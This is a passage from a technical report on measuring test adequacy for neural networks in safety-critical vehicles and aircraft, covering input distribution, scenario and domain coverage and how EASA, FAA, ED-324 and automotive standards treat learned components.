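| Classifying photographs | 11% | 11% to 12% | 25% to 43% |
| Predicting steering angles | 16% to 17% | 31% to 65% | 56% to 78% |

The figure for random selection on photographs omits one network because its printed value of 1.1% is probably a misprint for 11%. The coverage figure for digits may be too low. Selection stops when no remaining image fills a new cell, so a set can have fewer than 10,000 images, but the paper seems to divide the number of failures by 10,000 anyway.

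Coverage helped most with steering, where the test images came from different circumstances than the training images. But choosing the inputs the network was least certain about found more failures on every task. That method needs a surplus of tests to choose from, and it does not measure whether a finished test set is adequate. Byun and colleagues conclude that most of the criteria they tried, including several based on neurons, were not consistently better than random choice.

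### Input distribution coverage

With many learned features, covering every cell becomes impossible. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) uses up to 63 features with 20 intervals each, which gives about 10^82 cells. It therefore counts combinations of only a few features at a time. With 63 features, there are about 318 million combinations of three intervals from different features, and each test covers 39,711 of them.

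Their method has four steps:

1. A filter removes test inputs that do not resemble the training data.
2. An encoder turns each remaining input into a list of numbers. The method ignores any number that hardly varies between inputs.
3. The method divides each remaining number into intervals that are equally likely under a standard bell curve.
4. Coverage is the number of combinations that the tests contain, divided by the number that can plausibly occur.

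The inputs in the worked example are pictures of simple white shapes, with five useful features, each divided into four intervals. For simplicity, the example counts single intervals rather than combinations, so there are 20 to cover. The filter removes one of the four tests, a completely black picture, and the other three cover 11 intervals, or 55%. Two new pictures made with the decoder cover the remaining nine.

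Dola and colleagues used the same kind of picture to check whether coverage responds to the variety of tests or only to their number. They knew the true features of all 737,280 pictures, such as the size and position of the shape. In one case, adding about 12,000 pictures with shapes in a new size range raised coverage from 60.6% to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 with sizes already in the set raised it only to 63.2%. New feature values had the larger effect in 585 of 750 such comparisons. The main exception was rotation, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

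The evidence on failures is weaker. Dola and colleagues built series of 20 test sets, making each set by adding tests to the previous one. The rank correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified images was between 0.99 and 1. But adding tests can't lower coverage or the number of misclassifications, so the number of tests would have shown a similar correlation.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested the measure more stringently by using it to predict the share of faults that new test sets would detect. The predictions followed the actual shares closely (R² of at least 0.90), but the typical error was 18 percentage points, twice the error of predictions based on the mutation score.

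Input distribution coverage may be better than mutation at revealing a missing situation. Dola and colleagues split two standard test sets by content and compared the parts with the whole, using DeepCrime for the mutation scores:

| Test set | Mutation score | Input distribution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All digits | 100% | 59.3% |
| Digits that tilt left | 100% | 36.3% |
| Digits that tilt right | 93.3% | 32.8% |
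| All fashion items | 100% | 57.0% |
| Clothing only | 80.6% | 36.7% |
| Footwear and bags only | 91.9% | 25.2% |

A test set with no right-tilting digits still had a perfect mutation score. However, the smaller number of tests must account for part of the fall in coverage, and a comparison with random subsets of the same size would have shown how much.

Both methods learn their features from the training data, which is a serious limitation for safety. If those data contain no night images, the encoder may have no feature for darkness. The filter in Dola and colleagues' method could also discard night images from the test set as irrelevant. In their experiments, it rejected the vast majority of digit images with altered brightness. A handwritten list of operating conditions that included night would reveal the gap in both the training and the test data.

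The filter also takes over 99% of the running time. The whole calculation took about three hours for 10,000 photographs, but a faster filter cut this to 15 minutes. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) later used combinations of learned features to generate tests, including rare ones that make a network fail.

### Scenes and scenarios for vehicles

A vehicle's behaviour depends on where other road users are and how they move, which a list of weather and road types does not capture. Situation coverage, proposed for testing autonomous robots, is the share of all possible situations that the tests include. A situation consists of a starting state and rules for what can happen next, so it can develop differently depending on what the robot does. A fixed script in which a pedestrian always crosses at the same moment would miss most of these developments.

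Testers need a way to decide when two situations count as the same. *S3C* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) converts camera images into scene graphs, which record the objects in a scene and their spatial relations. For example, a graph might show a lorry ahead in the same lane and a cyclist to the right. Changing the lorry's colour would not alter the graph, but moving the cyclist into the lane would. In simulation, the method was better than existing techniques at distinguishing between classes of failure-causing inputs. Trials on public driving data showed both potential and shortcomings.

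Developers can also define the features themselves. *STARS* (Schallau, Mäckel and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for specifying features of the environment and measuring which scenarios the tests cover. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares traffic scenes with a set of handmade graphs of common situations. As an alternative, it trains a network to place similar scenes close together, so that testers can look for sparsely covered areas. The paper applies the framework to real traffic from the Argoverse 2.0 dataset and to simulated traffic.

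Another approach counts only the surroundings that could affect the vehicle. *PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) combines sensor readings with a calculation of where the vehicle could physically go, then approximates the relevant region with simple geometry. Across two autonomous vehicles in two simulators, coverage had a high positive correlation with the number of crashes found. *Towards Reliable AI* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2023) also reports a strong correlation between its adequacy measures and the number of bugs found in simulation. As with ordinary programs, such correlations are more informative if the test sets are the same size.

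Shin objects that scene and scenario coverage mostly treat the driving system as a black box. A test set could include every type of junction without triggering the mechanism that takes over when the camera fails. This is one reason he proposes mutating the messages between the system's parts.

### Omitted conditions and failures within a cell

Full coverage of a domain depends on which conditions the developers listed. The five conditions in the pedestrian example do not include whether the person is pushing a bicycle, so a test set could cover all 1,024 combinations without containing such a case. The list also depends on the method used to write it. The framework that Werner and colleagues applied to an aircraft collision avoidance system produced a more detailed domain than others had defined for the same use.

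Adding conditions to the list does not guarantee that it is complete. Ten conditions with four values each would give more than a million full combinations. The number of pairs of values would rise only to 720, but pairwise coverage would leave out a larger share of the full combinations.

A single test is also weak evidence about the rest of its cell. "Night, rain, city street, dark clothing, walking" fits countless images with different street lamps, reflections and distances. *The Need for Dependency Coverage for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) notes that many situations can likewise arise within one scenario. Applied Intuition, a company that sells simulation software, says that failures of driving systems are not continuous. A car that stops safely for a pedestrian at 20 metres and at 30 metres may still fail at 25.

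One test per cell is weak evidence. If the network gets one randomly drawn image right, the tester can be 95% confident only that it fails on less than 95% of the images in that cell. Lowering this limit to 5% takes 59 random images without a failure, or 60,416 images for all 1,024 cells.

### Coverage and failure rates

Domain coverage gives a rare combination of operating conditions the same weight as a common one. Statistical testing instead draws tests in proportion to how often each condition occurs in use, so the results can be used to estimate how often the system will fail.

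Suppose night rain makes up 2% of driving, and the network fails on 20% of images in night rain and 1% of all others. Its failure rate in use is

0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.38%.

A test set with equal numbers of images for each of the 16 combinations of time and weather would overstate the failure rate, at about 2.2%, because night rain would make up one sixteenth of the images, more than its share in operation. A representative sample of 1,000 images would give about the right rate, but only about 20 of the images would show night rain. The network would fail on about four of these, and this high failure rate in night rain would not be apparent from the overall accuracy of 98.6%.

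One reply to the objection about frequency is that coverage shows whether the tests included each listed condition, while statistical testing estimates how often the network will fail in use. Byun and colleagues make a similar distinction between finding inputs that a network gets wrong and measuring its performance on a sample that resembles real use. They consider measuring performance harder because nobody knows the true distribution of inputs.

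Their results show that the two aims can conflict. They scored each test set by how closely its mix of labels matched the training data, where 1 is a perfect match. On photographs, choosing the inputs the model was least certain about found the most failures but lowered this score from about 0.99 to between 0.78 and 0.90. On the steering task, where the pool of images was unbalanced, choosing tests for coverage raised the score from 0.64 to about 0.8. Images that match well on steering angles may still differ from real driving in other ways, such as weather.

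A developer can also combine the methods by testing a random sample from each cell and weighting the results by how often each cell occurs, as in the calculation above. This gives night rain enough tests without distorting the overall rate. But the developer has to know the frequencies, which can change when the car is sold in a rainier country.

For highly critical systems, the sample would also have to be impractically large, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. *Towards Traffic Scene Description* (2021) cites research suggesting that statistical validation of automated driving is difficult, if not impossible. Developers can still measure domain coverage, but they cannot determine the failure rate from it.

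## What do aviation, automotive and general AI standards now ask of learned components?

In its non-binding Concept Paper Issue 2 (2024), the European aviation regulator, EASA, asks developers to show that their tests cover the operational design domain of a learned component. Structural coverage still applies to the code that runs a network, but the paper's final checks on the network itself include neither neuron coverage nor a mutation score. EASA can refer to the paper in individual projects while it writes formal rules.

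The US regulator, the FAA, has so far worked from individual applications. A joint international committee is drafting a standard that both regulators could accept.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

DO-178C is a form of development assurance, in which developers justify confidence in software by controlling how they specify, write and check it. EASA calls the counterpart for machine learning "learning assurance". It consists of the planned activities used to show, with enough confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and cope with new inputs and disturbances.

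Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and the matching checks going up the right. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe a W-shaped version that EASA developed with the company Daedalean. One V covers the training of the network and the other covers its installation in the aircraft. Their example is a camera system that detects other aircraft. For such a system, the steps would be:

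1. **Requirements.** Engineers state the conditions in which the network must detect other aircraft and how often it may miss one.
2. **Data management.** They collect and label images, then divide them into training, validation and test data.
3. **Learning process management.** They decide which types of network to try, how to measure performance and what equipment to use for training.
4. **Training.** They train several networks and use the validation data to choose one.
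5. **Learning process verification.** They evaluate the chosen network on the test data and study its failures.
6. **Implementation.** They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. **Inference model verification.** They check that the converted network still performs as required and does not use too much time or memory.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** They confirm that the data matched the requirements and that everyone used the data correctly.
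9. **Requirements verification.** They test the complete system.

Developers may go back to the data or the training if the results in step 5 are poor. EASA warns that they may then need a new test set. If they adjust the network each time it fails on the same 10,000 images, they gradually fit it to those images, and a good final score no longer shows how it will perform on others.

### Coverage in EASA's guidance

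EASA expects the existing software guidance, in practice DO-178C, to be enough for the code that runs the trained network, perhaps with additions for issues such as memory management. At level C, developers would therefore still measure statement coverage of the loop that multiplies inputs by weights, even though a single input can execute all of it.

The checks on the network come near the end of the process, when developers confirm that their verification is complete. EASA intends these checks to support confidence that there is no unintended behaviour, which is also one of the purposes of structural coverage in DO-178C. They include confirming that:

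- the test data cover the whole operational design domain and are complete and representative enough;
- the tests and other checks cover every requirement for the component;
- the performance evaluation covers all pairs of domain parameters;
- the stability checks, which add disturbances such as sensor noise, cover the whole domain.

The rule about pairs lets the developer choose how many intervals to divide each parameter into. Suppose two of the parameters are altitude and the distance to another aircraft. Dividing each into two intervals gives four pairs to test, while dividing each into 100 gives 10,000. 100% coverage could therefore represent very different amounts of testing, depending on the number of intervals, just as multisection coverage depends on the number of sections.

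Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. A NASA report written to inform the FAA, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace Systems* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), defines a representative data set as one with the same proportions as real use. A complete one covers the valid combinations of conditions. A representative set may contain too few images of a rare condition, like night rain in the driving example, and adding more makes the set less representative. Agogino and colleagues accept such deliberate imbalance when it keeps a classifier from neglecting rare classes.

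Completeness and representativeness are also hard to measure. EASA commissioned a research project, *MLEAP*, to find practical methods for this and other parts of learning assurance. In *MLEAP*, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that influence the two properties, reviewed over 80 publications and tools, and tested the most promising methods on aviation tasks. Some methods gave useful results on tables of numbers and on images, but the speech experiments did not help. No method was sufficient on its own, and all of them needed experts to interpret the results carefully.

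Domain coverage is clearly related to the requirements, but two competent assessors could disagree about whether a data set achieves it. Neuron coverage has almost the opposite problem, since a program can calculate it exactly but it has no clear connection to safety.

Domain coverage cannot reveal unspecified behaviour, but EASA partly compensates by asking for robustness tests with inputs from outside the domain and with adversarial inputs, which do not come from the requirements. It adds that explainability, meaning information about how the network produces its results, also helps show that the network has no unintended functions. Mathematical proofs could help too, but EASA considers them limited for now to local evaluations, such as showing that small changes to one particular image cannot alter the answer, which does not establish the same for other images.

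### Stability instead of a mutation score

One of EASA's objectives is similar to mutation testing. Developers must analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, or how much the trained network changes when the training data or the random starting weights change. The suggested changes include replacing data points, adding noise and introducing labelling errors. *DeepMutation* makes similar changes before training to create mutants.

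These changes serve different purposes in stability analysis and mutation testing. Suppose a developer removes 5% of the training images, retrains the network several times, and sees no significant fall in accuracy. This is a good result for the stability analysis, because training does not depend too heavily on particular images. In mutation testing, it means the mutant has survived, so the tests may be too weak to detect the change. A developer who does the stability analysis already has many of the models needed for a mutation score, so calculating the score would take little extra work, although EASA does not ask for it in this objective.

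### Networks bought from a supplier

Developers sometimes buy a trained network and use only some of its functions. EASA asks them to analyse the unused functions and prepare to deactivate them. DO-178C treats deactivated code similarly, such as code for a feature that a particular configuration lacks.

The rule is harder to apply to a network. Suppose a developer buys a network that recognizes 1,000 kinds of object but needs it only to recognize aircraft. The developer can ignore the other 999 outputs, but the network may use the same weights to recognize birds and aircraft. Removing the weights for birds could make it worse at recognizing aircraft, while keeping them means that part of the unused function still runs, although its output has no direct effect.

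### Coverage of requirements by the data

Agogino and colleagues describe FLIP, a method for checking whether data cover the logic of a requirement. It resembles MC/DC but applies to formally written requirements instead of code. FLIP splits a requirement into its basic conditions and, for each one, requires an example that shows how the condition contributes to meeting the requirement.

Consider the rule for the highway network described earlier, that the car must not move left if another vehicle is there. A record in the data can meet this rule in two ways, because either the left lane is clear or the car does not move left. Two kinds of record isolate these conditions:

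| Vehicle on the left | Car moves left | What makes the record meet the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The lane is clear |
| Yes | No | The car does not move left |
| No | No | Both, so neither condition is isolated |

A data set of 100,000 records of the third kind never breaks the rule, but it contains no example of a car holding back because of another vehicle. A coverage check would reveal this gap, and a model checker could then determine what the missing examples should look like.

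This approach keeps the part of MC/DC that traces each condition to an outcome, without relying on a network's neurons. It works only for requirements that engineers can write in formal logic, and someone must label each image with the relevant facts. Agogino and colleagues do not say how much evidence each assurance level would require.

### Proposed European rules

EASA began to turn its guidance into rules with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment published on 10 November 2025. EASA says the notice is meant to set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. It contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, which a second proposal will apply to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that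 EASA had not yet published its responses.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the responsible person may be elsewhere or not involved at all.

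An unsigned summary of its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that EASA describes the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Developers can show that an output occurred within the declared conditions instead of tracing it to a rule. This replaces only part of what traceability provides, because it shows that the network was in a situation it was designed for but not that its output was right.

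According to the same summary, EASA also proposes to lower the required assurance level by one step for a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall, except for the most catastrophic failures. This would depart from traditional safety assessments, which consider the harm a system's failure could cause but give no credit for accidents it might prevent.

### A draft standard from industry and regulators

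ED-324, for which SAE International's designation is ARP6983, is a draft meant to become the common standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. In August 2025, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish it in June 2026. The target is now 31 December 2026, according to *WG-114*, the EUROCAE page for the committee responsible. The committee expects to publish supporting information and worked examples by June 2027.

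The first edition will cover only supervised learning, in which networks learn from examples with known answers. The network must stop learning before it enters service, and the edition cannot be used for aircraft functions above level C. Like EASA's guidance, the draft uses learning assurance and the W-shaped process. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that DO-178C will still apply unchanged to software that implements a network, and DO-254 to hardware that does.

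Neither their account of the draft nor the committee's slides mention a coverage criterion for neurons. The slides describe a performance-based approach, in which safety depends on meeting performance thresholds with an accepted level of error. The final text could contain more specific rules on coverage.

The draft and EASA's 2024 guidance both exclude learned components from levels A and B on aircraft, but they differ on air traffic systems on the ground. Those systems use a separate scale of software assurance levels, on which 1 is the most critical. The draft excludes learned components only from level 1, while EASA excludes them from levels 1 and 2 for now. A developer could therefore follow the draft for a level 2 system and still not get EASA's approval.

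### The FAA and the Collins network

The FAA prefers to use existing certification processes and to settle new questions through issue papers, which record how a particular applicant will show compliance. Its best-known example so far is the Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that a level D function was chosen to keep the trial's safety risk low.

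Collins first submitted a description of the network and its operational design domain, records of where the training data came from and how it trained the network, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence meets the requirements for several types of equipment approval. The FAA did not relax those requirements for the neural network.

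This is a favourable case for testing. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needed more computation, so developers may be able to use that algorithm as an oracle. They could run it on an ordinary computer to calculate the expected altitude for millions of inputs. A network that detects other aircraft in camera images usually has no such reference. The Collins approval therefore shows that a network can pass through the existing process, but not what evidence a camera network would need.

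The FAA has also told industry which characteristics of a trained model it expects applicants to address:

| Characteristic | What the applicant has to establish |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain |
| Expected error | How large its errors are likely to be in use |
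| Confidence | How good its calculated output is, in statistical terms |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid input values |

Applicants turn these into requirements and then provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. The last row is a type of domain coverage, so both regulators ask for domain coverage in some form.

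The FAA defines unintended behaviour more narrowly than usual, as the model's output for inputs outside the operational design domain. Any output within the domain counts as intended behaviour. In Cofer's collision avoidance example, the network failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. If that situation is within the domain, the failure would count as an error in intended behaviour. An applicant who reported only the average error could miss it, because the dangerous cases might be a tiny share of the total.

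### Cars, industry and general testing documents

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's systems. But a neural network that processes camera images can miss a pedestrian even when its code and hardware work as designed. ISO 21448 addresses such hazards, which result from limitations in a function's specification or performance. It distinguishes known driving scenarios from unknown ones, and safe scenarios from hazardous ones. Developers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover unknown hazardous ones. A coverage percentage can help only with the first task, because it is calculated over a list of known scenarios.

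More specific documents on AI are also appearing. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists ISO/PAS 8800:2024, on AI in road vehicles, and ISO 22440, on functional safety and AI systems, which was still a draft in June 2026. The draft succeeds ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on the same subject, and includes an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. An AI tool that writes tests could affect safety even in a car with no learned component, because it might produce wrong expected results.

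UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, is built around a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. A developer could offer neuron coverage as evidence, but would have to explain why higher coverage made dangerous failures less likely. That would be difficult because studies of neural coverage have had mixed results.

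Neural coverage features more clearly in general guidance on software testing. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, published in 2020, described several measures, including neuron coverage and sign-sign coverage. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies testers, also included such measures in its 2021 syllabus on AI testing. Neither document made them a condition for approving a safety-critical system, because a technical report provides information rather than requirements and a syllabus lists what candidates must learn for an exam.

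### Limits on criticality

EASA excludes levels A and B because there is little operating experience with learned components and because developers do not yet have accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at these levels. The limit applies to both the network and the handwritten code grouped with it. EASA intends to reconsider the limit when it has more experience. The committee behind ED-324 has reached the same limit for aircraft because its members, who include regulators, could not agree on guidance for levels A and B.

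Limiting learned components to levels C and D also postpones the difficult question of what should replace MC/DC and decision coverage for a neural network.

The FAA places more weight on evidence about the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency is concerned that ED-324 emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the deployed system. The concern is reasonable, because a careful process can still produce a network with a dangerous weakness. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) instead holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it.

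Testing the deployed model gives the strongest evidence when the acceptable error rate is fairly high. Confirming a rate of one in 1,000 means running the model on about 3,000 inputs drawn from real use without an error, which is practical for many networks. For the most critical functions, the acceptable rate is so low that confirming it would take an infeasible amount of testing, as Butler and Finelli found for conventional software.

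Process evidence does not remove the obstacle, because nobody has measured how much complete domain coverage or well-managed data lowers a network's failure rate. Learned components also lack the long safety record of conventional aviation software, which is a good reason to use them first in less critical functions.

Mathematical proof may avoid these limits because it can cover every input in a defined range, as in Cheng and colleagues' study of highway networks. Such a proof is evidence about the model itself and does not depend on a sample of tests. It would justify more confidence in a small network with a precise safety rule than in a large camera network, where engineers cannot easily define "pedestrian" mathematically.

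In practice, the two regulators differ more on what evidence to emphasize than on how critical the first applications should be. The FAA also plans to start with narrow functions at level D and expand as confidence grows. Both regulators want evidence about the data and the deployed model.

The table compares four of the aviation texts. A dash means the measure does not appear in EASA's closing checks, in the published descriptions of ED-324 and the Collins agreement, or in the FAA's list of characteristics.

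| Document | Status in December 2026 | Code coverage | Neural coverage | Data or domain coverage | Mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, Concept Paper Issue 2 | Published in 2024, not binding | Existing software rules for the code that runs the network | – | All requirements, the whole domain and all pairs of domain parameters | No score, but a similar analysis of training stability |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due by 31 December | DO-178C, unchanged | – | Quality criteria for training, validation and test data | – |
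| FAA, model characteristics | Expectations presented to industry | Existing software rules | – | Data must cover the valid inputs | – |
| FAA agreement with Collins | Approved for a level D function | None required at level D | – | Description of the domain and training data | – |
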